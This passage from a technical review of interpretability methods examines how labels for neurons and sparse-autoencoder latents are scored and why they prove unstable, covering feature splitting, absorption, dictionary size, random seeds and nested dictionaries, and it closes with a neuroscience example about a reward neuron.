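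Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probe sets that resemble the network's training data. The resulting label describes the unit's usual behaviour better, though it could still leave out what the unit does on unusual inputs.

### One neuron in three kinds of text

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, had found a similar problem in BERT, a language model from 2018. They looked at the sentences that most activated one neuron in its last layer. The top questions from the website Quora were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates and described historical events. The top sentences from novels described people taking things out of a pocket or a case.

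The team then showed annotators the ten most activating sentences for each of 25 neurons, along with sets of randomly chosen sentences, without saying which sets were which. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' sets and 14% of the random ones. Across four collections of text, the neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each.

Random directions in BERT's activity gave almost the same result as neurons, with patterns in 82% of sets. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this by noting that sentences with similar meanings lie close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction often come from the same small cluster and share a topic. Each collection of text also occupies its own region, so the same direction ends in a different cluster for each collection.

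This seems to conflict with Network Dissection, where rotating the units removed most of the matches. Both the networks and the tests differ. A label's overlap score falls whenever the concept appears without activating the unit. A search for patterns in ten sentences does not count the other sentences in which the pattern occurs, so this test is much easier to pass.

Pooling the collections would not necessarily reveal all the patterns either. For 62% of the pairs of collections, the ranges of the ten highest activations did not overlap, so the ten highest activations in the pooled text would all come from one collection and would not show the other's pattern.

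The labels also depended on the annotators. One found 23 patterns in 40 directions, while another found 40 patterns in 25 directions. Still, some relationships between neurons and words held across collections. Within a single collection, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation for 23% to 30% of the word–neuron pairs tested. This was true in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs, but that is far more than chance would produce.

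### Language models as labellers

A fixed list of concepts seriously limits the labelling of language models, whose units can respond to almost anything in text. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) replaced the list with free-form descriptions written by GPT-4. GPT-4 writes a short explanation of a neuron's activity from examples, then uses only that explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each word or part of a word in some text. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

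The team applied this to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, an older language model. According to OpenAI's summary, more than 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. OpenAI notes that some neurons may respond to many concepts, or to a single concept for which people have no word. We can't tell from a low score which is the case, just as we can't tell from a low overlap score whether "canid" is missing from the vocabulary.

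High scores were unreliable too. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 explanations that had scored at least 0.8. For each one, they generated sentences containing words that fitted the explanation, and collected other sentences that activated the neuron. The neurons were active on only 64% of the words that fitted, and only 50% of the activating words fitted the explanation. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" responded in a sentence about Wednesday but not in one about Thursday.

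Huang and colleagues show how a wrong label can get a high score. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The original score used ten texts, five that strongly activated the neuron and five chosen at random. If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random texts contains it and exposes the mistake is about 0.5%. This label is too broad, whereas "dog" was too narrow for the canid unit, but both errors go undetected because the probe set lacks the inputs that would expose them.

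Among the 300 explanations, the original score had a correlation of −0.1 with accuracy on the new tests. The sample included only explanations with scores of at least 0.8, which left little variation in the score, so it may still help separate good labels from bad ones.

The labels were also often vague, with more than 30% of the explanations containing the phrase "related to". If a label is "dogs and related animals", one reader may expect the unit to respond to wolves and another may not. The score therefore depends partly on how the second model interprets the first model's explanation.

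### Which scores detect a bad label?

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, put 18 ways of scoring labels into one framework. Each compares a list of the unit's activations with a list showing which inputs fit the label. We can apply three of them to the canid unit, supposing that the probe set also contains 100 other animals:

| Label | Share of active images that fit the label | Share of images fitting the label that are active | IoU |
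|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Canid | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Animal | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The middle columns give recall and precision. The right label, "canid", has the same recall as "animal", which is too broad, and the same precision as "dog", which is too narrow. Its overlap score is higher than either of theirs.

Researchers often check labels by showing people the inputs that most activate a unit and asking whether the label fits. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this measures only recall. In a test of this kind by Bau and colleagues, people accepted 71% of the program's labels in the last of five layers, compared with 91% of labels written by other people. This is evidence that the labels fitted the strongest responses, but an overly broad label could also have passed.

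To test the 18 scores, Oikarinen and colleagues made the correct label too narrow by randomly removing half of the inputs that fitted it, and made it too broad by adding others. A reliable score should fall in both cases. Only five passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, and two scores that combine precision and recall. Correlation failed when the team calculated it from only the inputs that activated the unit most and a random sample, as Bills and colleagues had done.

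One of the scores that failed is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen active input fits the label better than a randomly chosen inactive one, with ties counting as half. Suppose a unit is active on 100 of 10,000 inputs, and its label covers those 100 and 100 others. The label is twice as broad as it should be, so the IoU is 0.5. But the AUC is about 0.995, because the label wrongly covers only about 1% of the inactive inputs.

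Using harder inactive inputs would make the AUC a stricter test. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are models trained to rebuild a network's activations from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary. Researchers call each entry a latent or a feature and label it much as they would a neuron. The paper's harder inputs are texts on which the latent is inactive but another latent with a similar direction is active, much as a test of a supposed dog unit might use wolves.

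### Do the scores and explainers agree?

Researchers often score the labels of SAE latents by detection, in which a language model reads a label and guesses which texts activate the latent. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that one detection-based system costs about 150 times less than the original approach, which predicted the activation for each word.

Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested whether the scores are stable. For about 250 latents from each of two language models, they changed the collection of text, the random draw of activating examples, the model that wrote the label, or the label's wording. They calculated the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between latents. This share is 1 if every latent keeps its score and about 0 if a latent's score under one condition does not help predict its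 score under another.

| What changed | Predicting activations (Pythia / Apertus) | Detection (Pythia / Apertus) |
|---|---|---|
| Collection of text | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 |
| Model writing the label | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 |

The scores therefore depended far more on the examples than on which explainer was used, GPT-4o mini or Gemini Flash. For both scoring methods, the ten best-labelled latents in one random draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as would be expected by chance, or less. A latent's score can differ between collections of text for a real reason, such as the latent responding only to computer code, but this can't explain why the scores changed between random draws from the same collection.

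Average scores did not show this instability. The average AUC for detection in the smaller model stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text. Given one active and one inactive text, a scorer using the labels would therefore pick the active one about two thirds of the time. This is better than chance, but the labels leave much of the latents' behaviour unexplained.

Detection was the most stable of the four scores that van der Ben and colleagues tested, but it uses the AUC, which failed Oikarinen and colleagues' tests. The two findings are compatible, since missing many mistakes can make a score fairly consistent. Van der Ben and colleagues say they studied whether scores are consistent, not whether they measure interpretability.

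High agreement between judges can also be misleading. In *C²R* (2026), a language model wrote labels from 15 examples, and GPT-5 mini predicted whether each latent would be active on 15 new ones. Its answers matched people's 97.3% of the time, with a correlation of 0.74. If both figures describe the same yes-or-no answers, they are consistent with only about 5% of the answers being yes. Always answering no would then match people about 95% of the time, so the correlation is more informative. GPT-5 mini's scores correlated with those of the larger GPT-5 at 0.81 to 0.94.

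*DECODE* (2026) tests whether language models agree on what a latent's label should be, which is a separate question from whether there is agreement that a label predicts activity. It collects explanations from three models for each of 16,384 latents, splits them into phrases and groups similar phrases, so a phrase used by only one model indicates disagreement. However, some of the explanations came from models that had received different inputs, so a disagreement may reflect the examples rather than the models. *SAGE* (2025) avoids this problem when comparing two labelling procedures by giving both the same examples and using GPT-5 to write the explanations in both.

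Agreement between explainers is also weaker evidence if they are not independent. *SAEExplainer* (2026) trains new explainers partly on labels that GPT-4o mini wrote. If one of these explainers calls the canid unit a dog unit, it may have learned that mistake from GPT-4o mini.

### Does the network use what the label describes?

Even a perfect label for a unit's activity might describe something that the network never uses. If no later part of the network received input from the canid unit, "canid" would still score 0.80, but switching the unit off would have no effect. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops, which could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter or helping to count sentences. The label "full stops" is equally accurate in both cases.

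Huang and colleagues tested for such effects by copying activations from one input to another. For example, GPT-2 completes "The year after 2000 is" with 2001. If a set of neurons carries the year, copying their activations from this sentence into "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer from 2024 to 2001.

They used tasks of this kind involving numbers, verbs, times and places. For each concept, they ranked neurons by how well they represented it according to GPT-4's explanations, then copied the activations of the highest-ranked ones. In most tasks, this changed the answer about as often as copying those of randomly chosen neurons. It did better than random choice for numbers, but still much worse than ranking neurons by how strongly their activity correlated with the relevant words.

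The simple ranking is an important control because it shows that the tasks could detect useful neurons. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons in this ranking accounted for 80% of the effect. But Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough. The failure may therefore come partly from labelling neurons one at a time, so labels of SAE latents might not do equally badly.

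Shi and colleagues similarly warn that an SAE latent can be easy to describe without being one the network uses. They cite experiments in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests, including how well descriptions predicted activity. The random directions in BERT are a similar case. Even if a label predicts when a latent is active, that is weak evidence that training the SAE discovered a variable of the network.

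### How far the comparison with task variables goes

In both fields, leaving out an input can change the label. Removing wolves from the probe set has the same effect as never offering the animal two drops of juice with certainty, which made the nonlinear reward neuron look linear. Adding "canid" to the vocabulary is like describing the offers by their expected value.

Researchers can sometimes use the same tests on brains and networks. Janini and Cichy (2026), in *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, searched eight image networks for units that responded more to faces than to objects and scenes, then tested those units on two further sets of images. As a group, the units in the final stage of the networks still responded more to faces, but those in earlier stages did not, so labels based only on the original images would have been misleading.

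The researchers also showed 40 categories of image to the networks and to 32 people in a brain scanner. The average responses of the networks' face units correlated at 0.73 with those of a face-selective region of the human brain, and still at 0.59 when the researchers left out faces. Both the units and the brain region preferred curved textures and objects to angular ones. The label "face" describes their strongest preference, but a probe set containing only faces, objects and scenes would have hidden the preference for curves.

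The comparison fails because pitch and context are separate variables that an experimenter can cross, whereas "dog" and "wolf" are two values of one variable, species. An ANOVA with species as its only variable would class the canid unit as pure, although the same unit looks polysemantic to someone who has the words "dog" and "wolf" but not "canid". None of these scores settles whether the unit's content is dogs, wolves or canids.

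Networks are also much easier to observe than brains. Researchers can run a network on any input, read every unit, and copy or change activations exactly. A trained network normally gives the same activations for the same input, so researchers do not need repeated trials to average out noise. If they suspect that a dog unit also responds to wolves, they can test it on wolves, whereas an experimenter who thinks of a missing condition after recording from a brain may never find the same neuron again.

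In practice, researchers use only part of this access. Van der Ben and colleagues sampled 10,000 short sequences from each collection of text, and many tests examine a few hundred latents because every label and score costs money. Larger samples would make the scores more stable, but researchers would still have to choose which inputs to include and in what proportions. Even with millions of pictures, a unit's overlap score for "dog" would depend on how many showed dogs.

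## Choosing the size of a sparse autoencoder

Researchers must choose the number of latents in an SAE before they can label them. SAEs of different sizes represent the same activity with different latents, and a latent that looks pure in a small SAE may have only mixed counterparts in a large one. Choosing a size therefore means choosing a basis, much as an experimenter does when choosing task variables.

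### How the method works

An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns a list of the network's activations, $x$, into a list of latent activations, $f$, which is usually longer. The decoder turns $f$ into $\hat{x}$, an approximation of $x$:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

In the original design, $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero, so a latent is either silent or has a positive activation. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one latent's direction in the network's activity space, and these directions make up the dictionary. Researchers run the network on a large body of text and adjust the weights $W$ and offsets $b$ to minimise

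$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activation of the latents, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, explain why training usually also fixes the length of every direction at 1. Otherwise, the SAE could halve a latent's activation and double the length of its direction, which would halve that latent's contribution to the penalty without making the activations sparser.

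The penalty also makes activations too small. If a latent's true value is $a$ and no other latent is active, the loss is lowest at $f = a - \lambda/2$. TopK SAEs avoid this by keeping only the $k$ largest latent activations for each input, with no penalty on their size.

Researchers developed the sparse autoencoder (SAE) method because individual neurons were hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes one neuron in a small language model that was active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic used an SAE to look for units that were easier to interpret in a one-layer language model. Anthropic's summary of the paper reports that the researchers decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features.

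When there are more directions than dimensions, many combinations of latents can produce the same activity, so a sparse autoencoder relies on sparsity to select one. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate this by representing colours in two dimensions. Red, green and blue are directions 120 degrees apart, so equal amounts of all three cancel. A dark red with only one third of full red therefore has the same representation as a salmon with full red and two thirds each of green and blue. If at most two of the three directions can be active, only the dark red is allowed. This limit makes the answer unique, but wrong if the original colour was salmon.

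In this example, we know the three directions in advance. An SAE has to learn its directions, and the result depends on the number of latents, the strength of the penalty, the training text and the random seed, which sets the initial weights.

### Splitting

Bricken and colleagues increased the size of their dictionary from 512 latents to more than 131,000. In a small dictionary, one latent responded to base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as a string of ordinary characters. In a larger dictionary, three latents replaced it, one for letters, one for digits and one for base64 that encodes plain text. Researchers call this feature splitting.

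A larger dictionary splits latents because doing so can reduce error without making the description less sparse. Suppose that base64 letters produce the activity (3, 1) and digits produce (3, −1). A single latent pointing along the first axis reproduces the 3 but not the 1 or −1, leaving a squared error of 1 for every character. Two latents, one for letters and one for digits, leave no error. Only one is active at a time, so the description is as sparse as before.

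Splitting would help the SAE in the same way if the activity varied continuously, so it doesn't prove that the network distinguishes separate kinds of input. Shi and colleagues describe a demonstration by Makelov and colleagues that used artificial data with only two features, one for each of two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions. For every penalty weight up to about 7, a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower total of error and penalty than the best dictionary with two latents. A better score for a larger dictionary is therefore weak evidence that its extra latents correspond to anything in the network.

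Some splits follow a recognisable distinction. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. In one SAE, one latent responded to words starting with a lowercase "l" and another to words starting with a capital "L". Chanin and colleagues consider such splits mostly harmless, because both latents are easy to identify and can be used together to detect words starting with either form of the letter.

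Splitting a latent can still change whether it counts as pure. If the variables are a word's first letter and whether that letter is a capital, a single "starts with L" latent is pure for the letter. If it splits into one latent for "L" and another for "l", both are nonlinear mixed, because each responds to only one combination of letter and case. If we instead treat "L" and "l" as two values of one variable, the first character, all three latents are pure.

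### Why the penalty favours mixed latents

A large SAE can also combine latents that a small one keeps separate. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and represent a blue square with two of them. A larger SAE might learn nine latents, one for each combination, and represent the blue square with one.

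The sparsity penalty is lower when one latent represents a combination of features than when a separate latent represents each feature. Suppose that colour and shape each add an arrow of length 1 to the network's activity, at right angles to each other. Separate latents for blue and square reproduce the activity exactly with a total activation of 2. A single "blue square" latent, which points diagonally between the arrows, also reproduces it exactly, but with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. With ten colours and ten shapes, separate latents take up 20 places in the dictionary and combinations take up 100, so only a large dictionary has room for all the combinations.

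The network in this example represents colour and shape additively, but every latent in the larger dictionary is nonlinear mixed for the two variables. So finding many nonlinear mixed latents in an SAE is not evidence that the network mixes the variables nonlinearly. Researchers would have to measure the interaction between colour and shape in the network's own activity to show that it does.

### Absorption

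Absorption is a less visible problem, in which a latent keeps its apparent meaning but acquires exceptions. Suppose that a sample of text contains 100 words starting with S, of which 10 are the word "short", and that the dictionary has one latent for "starts with S" and another for "short". The SAE can represent "short" in two ways:

| | Both latents active on "short" | Only the "short" latent active |
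|---|---|---|
| Activations of the "starts with S" latent | 100 | 90 |
| Activations of the "short" latent | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 110 | 100 |

In the second column, the direction of the "short" latent includes the S direction, so the reconstruction is just as good with ten fewer activations. The saving is smaller under a penalty on total activation. If the two directions are perpendicular and each has a value of 1, the total falls from 110 to about 104, because the "short" latent now needs an activation of 1.41 each time it fires.

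A researcher who looks only at the words that activate the general latent won't notice the exception, because they all start with S.

Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption in artificial data with four features at right angles to one another, using an SAE with exactly four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. They then made one feature occur only when another did, as "short" occurs only with "starts with S". The latent for the general feature stopped responding whenever the specific feature was present, though the SAE still recovered the two unrelated features. Giving the SAE the correct number of latents therefore doesn't prevent absorption.

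They found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B. One latent identified words starting with S fairly well, with a score of 0.81, where 1 means no misses or false alarms. It did not activate on "short", but a latent for that word did. The "short" latent was only slightly aligned with the S direction, about a fifth as much as the general latent, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Switching it off made the model much less likely to name S as the first letter of "short". After the researchers removed the S direction from the latent, switching it off had no significant effect.

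Absorption was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Shi and colleagues report that average rates reached about 0.35, but these figures depend on hand-set thresholds and come only from first-letter tests. Chanin and colleagues think their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where one latent clearly takes over and the general latent does not activate at all.

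A small dictionary creates the opposite problem. Shi and colleagues describe work on hedging, in which an SAE with too few latents merges features that often occur together. An SAE also mixes correlated features when too few latents are active, and it can learn mixtures that make little sense when too many are.

### What a larger dictionary adds

Leask and colleagues tested whether any dictionary size would give the right list of units. They call units canonical if the list is unique and complete and no unit divides into smaller ones. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents. The average reconstruction error fell from 2.72 to 1.14. The first doubling reduced it by 18% and the last still reduced it by 6%, so the error doesn't indicate a natural place to stop.

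They moved latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one to find out what the extra latents do. Adding a latent should improve the reconstruction if it carries information that the smaller SAE lacks, and worsen it if the smaller SAE already has that information, because the reconstruction would then include it twice.

The researchers could usually predict whether adding a latent to the smaller SAE would reduce its error. They used the cosine similarity between directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In GPT-2, latents tended to reduce the error if their closest match in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity below 0.7. When the researchers compared dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents, 657 latents in the larger one fell below this threshold. Adding all of them reduced the smaller SAE's error by almost 10%.

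One of these latents responded to the phrase "make sure", and no latent in the smaller SAE was similar to it. The smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher when this latent was active than when it was inactive, while the larger SAE's error was only 0.29 higher. The smaller SAE was missing information, not just describing "make sure" more coarsely.

The remaining latents in the larger SAE resembled ones in the smaller SAE, and some resembled several at once, as a "blue square" latent would resemble latents for "blue" and "square". To test whether large SAEs contain such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 latent directions of one SAE. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and used about four to rebuild each direction. It rebuilt a latent for Albert Einstein from latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital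 E. Given only descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

This is good evidence that many latents can be divided, but it doesn't establish that the parts are the network's real units. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. The researchers also had to choose its size, and a different size might have divided the Einstein latent differently. Shi and colleagues add that the meta-SAE reconstructs the dictionary's weights and was not tested on the network's activity.

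Leask and colleagues recommend choosing an SAE's size to suit the task. They tried to classify eight collections of text using a single latent from each SAE, and the effect of size on accuracy varied across collections.

### Changing only the random seed

Even SAEs of the same size don't always find the same latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both had 32,768 latents and saw the same text in the same order, so they differed only in the random seed. The researchers paired the latents one to one to maximize average cosine similarity, once using encoder weights and once using decoder weights. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

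Only 42% of the latents were shared. In Llama 3 8B, a larger model, 30% were shared for an SAE with 131,000 latents. Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

On average, latents that appeared in more SAEs had labels that predicted their activity better, but some unshared latents also had accurate labels, so not all unshared latents were noise. One of them, which a researcher with only the other SAE would have missed, responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 out of 1.

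Leask and colleagues had reported much better agreement between SAEs of the same size, with 94% of the latents in one having a close match in the other. Several differences could explain the gap. Their criterion used only decoder directions. Their two dictionaries had 3,072 latents each, according to Shi and colleagues, and Paulo and Belrose found that agreement falls as dictionaries grow. Paulo and Belrose also found higher agreement for SAEs trained with a penalty on total activation, like those of Leask and colleagues, than for the TopK SAEs they used in most of their tests.

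The training objective matters too. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to a change of seed, which here also changed the sample of text. But according to Shi and colleagues, SAEs trained only to preserve the network's output learned different latents from different seeds, while those trained to reconstruct the activations were stable.

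We should expect the training text to affect which latents an SAE learns, because a latent reduces the total error only when it is active. If "short" occurs ten times in one body of text and a thousand times in another, a latent for "short" can reduce the total error far more in the second, so an SAE trained on that text is more likely to learn one. More text doesn't necessarily make SAEs learn the same latents. Paulo and Belrose found that longer training increased agreement between seeds, but *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) states in its subtitle that "Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility", meaning that two SAEs can perform similarly well with different latents.

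### Different latents in the same plane

Unstable latents can still reflect stable structure. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent days and months on circles. Suppose that a network places the twelve months at equal distances around a circle, and that an SAE has three latents to describe them. They could point towards January, May and September. They could also point towards March, July and November:

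| | First dictionary | Second dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Directions | January, May, September | March, July, November |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Most latents active at once | 2 | 2 |
| Total activation over the 12 months | 19.4 | 19.4 |

Both dictionaries have the same loss, so which one an SAE learns depends on the random seed. Each latent is 60 degrees from its nearest counterpart in the other dictionary, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none of them would count as shared. A researcher might label one latent "winter" and find no such latent in the other SAE. But both dictionaries span the same plane and carry the same information about the month.

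In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in real SAEs. For each latent, they estimated the probability that a similar one would reappear in an independently trained SAE. Stable latents carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activity and preserve the model's predictions. Unstable latents had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text, but as a group they reflected low-dimensional structure that recurred across seeds. In artificial data with known features, SAEs also recovered the right subspace but divided it into different latents each time.

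Latents can also split when the network has only one circular variable, as in the month example. With twelve latents, the SAE could assign one to each month, and the total activation would fall from 19.4 to 12. If the network represented dates instead of months, the splitting could continue until there were 365 latents. Each would respond to something real, but their number would reflect the size of the dictionary rather than the number of variables in the network.

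To tell whether a split follows a real hierarchy, researchers need evidence from outside the SAE. In GPT-2 small, one binary variable in a grammatical task was split across at least ten latents. Each responded to a small set of prompts with no obvious common meaning, and the sets mostly did not overlap. Shi and colleagues suggest testing whether such latents play different causal roles, and found no study that had established this for these latents. If changing any of them had the same effect on the model's output, the distinction between them would exist only in the SAE's dictionary.

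### Nested dictionaries

One response to absorption is to use several sizes at once. Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, arrange their latents in order and have to reconstruct the activity from the first few, then from a larger group that includes them, and so on. With group sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots$, the loss becomes

$$L = \sum_j \|x - \hat{x}_{m_j}\|^2 + \text{sparsity penalty},$$

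where $\hat{x}_{m_j}$ is the reconstruction from only the first $m_j$ latents.

This discourages absorption in the earlier example of the word "short". Suppose the first group contains the "starts with S" latent and only the second group adds the "short" latent. If the general latent does not activate on "short", the first group can no longer reproduce the S direction there, which adds 1 to its squared error for each occurrence. Absorption still removes ten activations, but it now adds 10 to the error. If the penalty adds a fixed amount per activation, absorption lowers the total loss only if that amount exceeds 1.

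*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested the idea on artificial data in which specific features always occurred with a general one. An ordinary SAE with as many latents as there were features still absorbed the general feature, but a Matryoshka SAE of the same size did not. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that, on a set of standard tests with Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs had substantially less absorption and splitting than other designs and formed fewer combined latents.

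A 2026 audit of these tests, which Shi and colleagues discuss, advised against using two of the scores. This makes the overall ranking of SAE designs less reliable, but Matryoshka SAEs still do better on a score that passed the audit and on the absorption score, which the audit did not examine.

With nesting, researchers still have to choose the size of every group. Shi and colleagues object that the method imposes a hierarchy in advance without establishing that the network uses it. *Attribution-Guided Distillation* adds that nesting doesn't guarantee that different training runs will produce the same latents.

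### Training for consistency

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should make reproducibility a goal and measure it routinely. Their measure matches the latents of two SAEs and averages the similarity between the latents in each pair. With suitable design choices, TopK SAEs trained on a language model's activations scored 0.80. Matched latents also tended to have more similar explanations when consistency was higher.

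This conflicts less with Paulo and Belrose's results than it seems to, because the average similarity can be high even when many matches are poor. If 60% of the pairs have a similarity of 0.95 and the other 40% have 0.575, the average is 0.80, even though that 40% falls below the threshold of 0.7.

Consistency also isn't enough to show that the latents are correct. A "dictionary" made of the network's own neurons would be identical in every run, yet researchers turned to SAEs because those neurons were hard to interpret. SAEs can also agree because they started from the same dictionary. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Brzozowski and Chung of archetypal SAEs, a design with a reputation for stability. These SAEs all had the same starting dictionary, so they agreed perfectly before any training. When the researchers started them independently, the design had no advantage in making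 the dictionaries more similar.

A more drastic approach, which Barez and colleagues describe in a 2026 method, is to change the network by training a language model together with its SAE and pushing the dictionary's directions closer to right angles with each other. This makes the decomposition unique and easier to recover, but the latents then represent the retrained model's activity, which may be organised differently from the original's.

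### Refined latents and missing latents

When a latent from one dictionary has no exact match in another, we need to know whether the second dictionary has refined it or lost it. Suppose that a latent in a small SAE responds to 100 words starting with L. Here are three things we might find in a larger SAE:

| Latents in the larger SAE | What happened to the old latent |
|---|---|
| "Capital L" is active on 30 of the words and "lowercase l" on the other 70 | Refined |
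| "Starts with L" is active on 90 and "lion" on the other 10 | Partly absorbed |
| No small group of latents covers more than 15 | Missing |

If the latent was refined, we can reconstruct it by checking whether either of the new ones is active. Both dictionaries then support the claim that the network distinguishes words starting with L. The number of features involved and whether the latents are pure differ between the dictionaries, so we need to name the dictionary when we make claims about either. For a refined latent, it makes more sense to identify the feature with the whole family of latents than with any one member.

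Partial absorption requires more caution. Adding the "lion" latent to the general one recovers all 100 words, but the "lion" latent presumably also carries information about animals. Changing it to test the effect of the letter L would change that information too.

If the latent is missing from the larger SAE, we lose a reason to think it is one of the network's own units. But the network might still represent the property, and we can test this by adding the old latent to the larger SAE. If the reconstruction improves, the larger dictionary had left something out, as the small GPT-2 dictionary did with "make sure". If it doesn't, the larger SAE may carry the same information along other directions, as in the example of the months, and we should look for a subspace that both dictionaries share.

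Researchers can also test for the property without an SAE. Chanin and colleagues trained a linear classifier for each letter directly on Gemma's activations, and on average these classifiers identified first letters better than the best latents of any SAE in the study. The network could therefore contain the information about a letter even when an SAE had no clean latent for it.

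## Deciding between rival sets of variables

A neuron's label depends on the task variables, and an SAE's latents depend on its size, but some descriptions are better than others. A good description should predict responses to conditions that researchers didn't use to fit it. It may also recur in other animals, networks or training runs, match a physical fact about the neurons, or predict what happens when researchers change the neurons' activity. These criteria sometimes favour different descriptions.

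### New offers for the reward neuron

The reward neuron that fires at 8, 12, 12 and 20 spikes per second is pure for expected value and nonlinear mixed for size and probability. If both labels stand for the formula 4 + 8 × size × probability, no experiment can choose between them. An experiment can only separate accounts that predict different rates. Here are three that fit the original four offers exactly:

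- **Expected value:** the rate is 4 + 8 × expected value.
- **Weighted sum:** the neuron adds size to twice the probability, and its rate rises steeply with the total $x$, as $4 + 2^x$.
- **Categories:** the neuron fires at 8, plus 4 if the offer is large (two drops or more), plus 4 if it is certain, plus another 4 if it is both.

To separate them, we can add offers that have the same expected value as old ones but a different size and probability:

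| Offer | Expected value | Rate if expected value | Rate if weighted sum | Rate if categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One drop, probability 1 (old) | 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Two drops, probability 0.5 (old) | 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Four drops, probability 0.25 (new) | 1 | 12 | 26.6 | 12 |
| Two drops, probability 1 (old) | 2 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Four drops, probability 0.5 (new) | 2 | 20 | 36 | 12 |

The first new offer rules out either the weighted sum or both of its rivals, but it can't separate expected value from categories. The second new offer separates them, because a neuron that uses categories will fire 8 fewer spikes per second for four drops at even odds than for two certain drops. With 10 trials per offer and the same standard deviation as before (5), that difference is about 3.6 standard errors. Detecting the neuron's original interaction as clearly took about 100 trials per condition.

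The test doesn't depend on the scale of the rates, because equal rates stay equal if we take their logarithms.

One weakness is that four drops is more than the animal was offered before. If the neuron fails the test, a defender of expected value could reply that its response to size levels off above two drops. We could avoid this by offering 1.5 drops with probability 2/3, which lies inside the original range. But the expected-value account then predicts 12 and the weighted-sum account 11.1, and separating them by three standard errors would take about 300 trials.

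The choice of offers should also take the animal's preferences into account. For the gamble-loving animal described earlier, with $\alpha = 0.5$, two drops at probability 0.25 are worth as much as one certain drop. A neuron that fires at $4 + 8V$, where $V$ is subjective value, fires at 12 for both offers. If $V$ is expected value instead, the neuron fires at 8 for the gamble and 12 for the certain drop. The experiment therefore needs some offers with equal expected values and others that the animal treats as equally good.

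A model with a separate firing rate for every combination of size and probability can fit any result after the experiment, but it can't predict the rates for new offers. If the neuron passes the tests, it is still nonlinear mixed for size and probability, but expected value is the preferable description because that single variable predicted the new rates.

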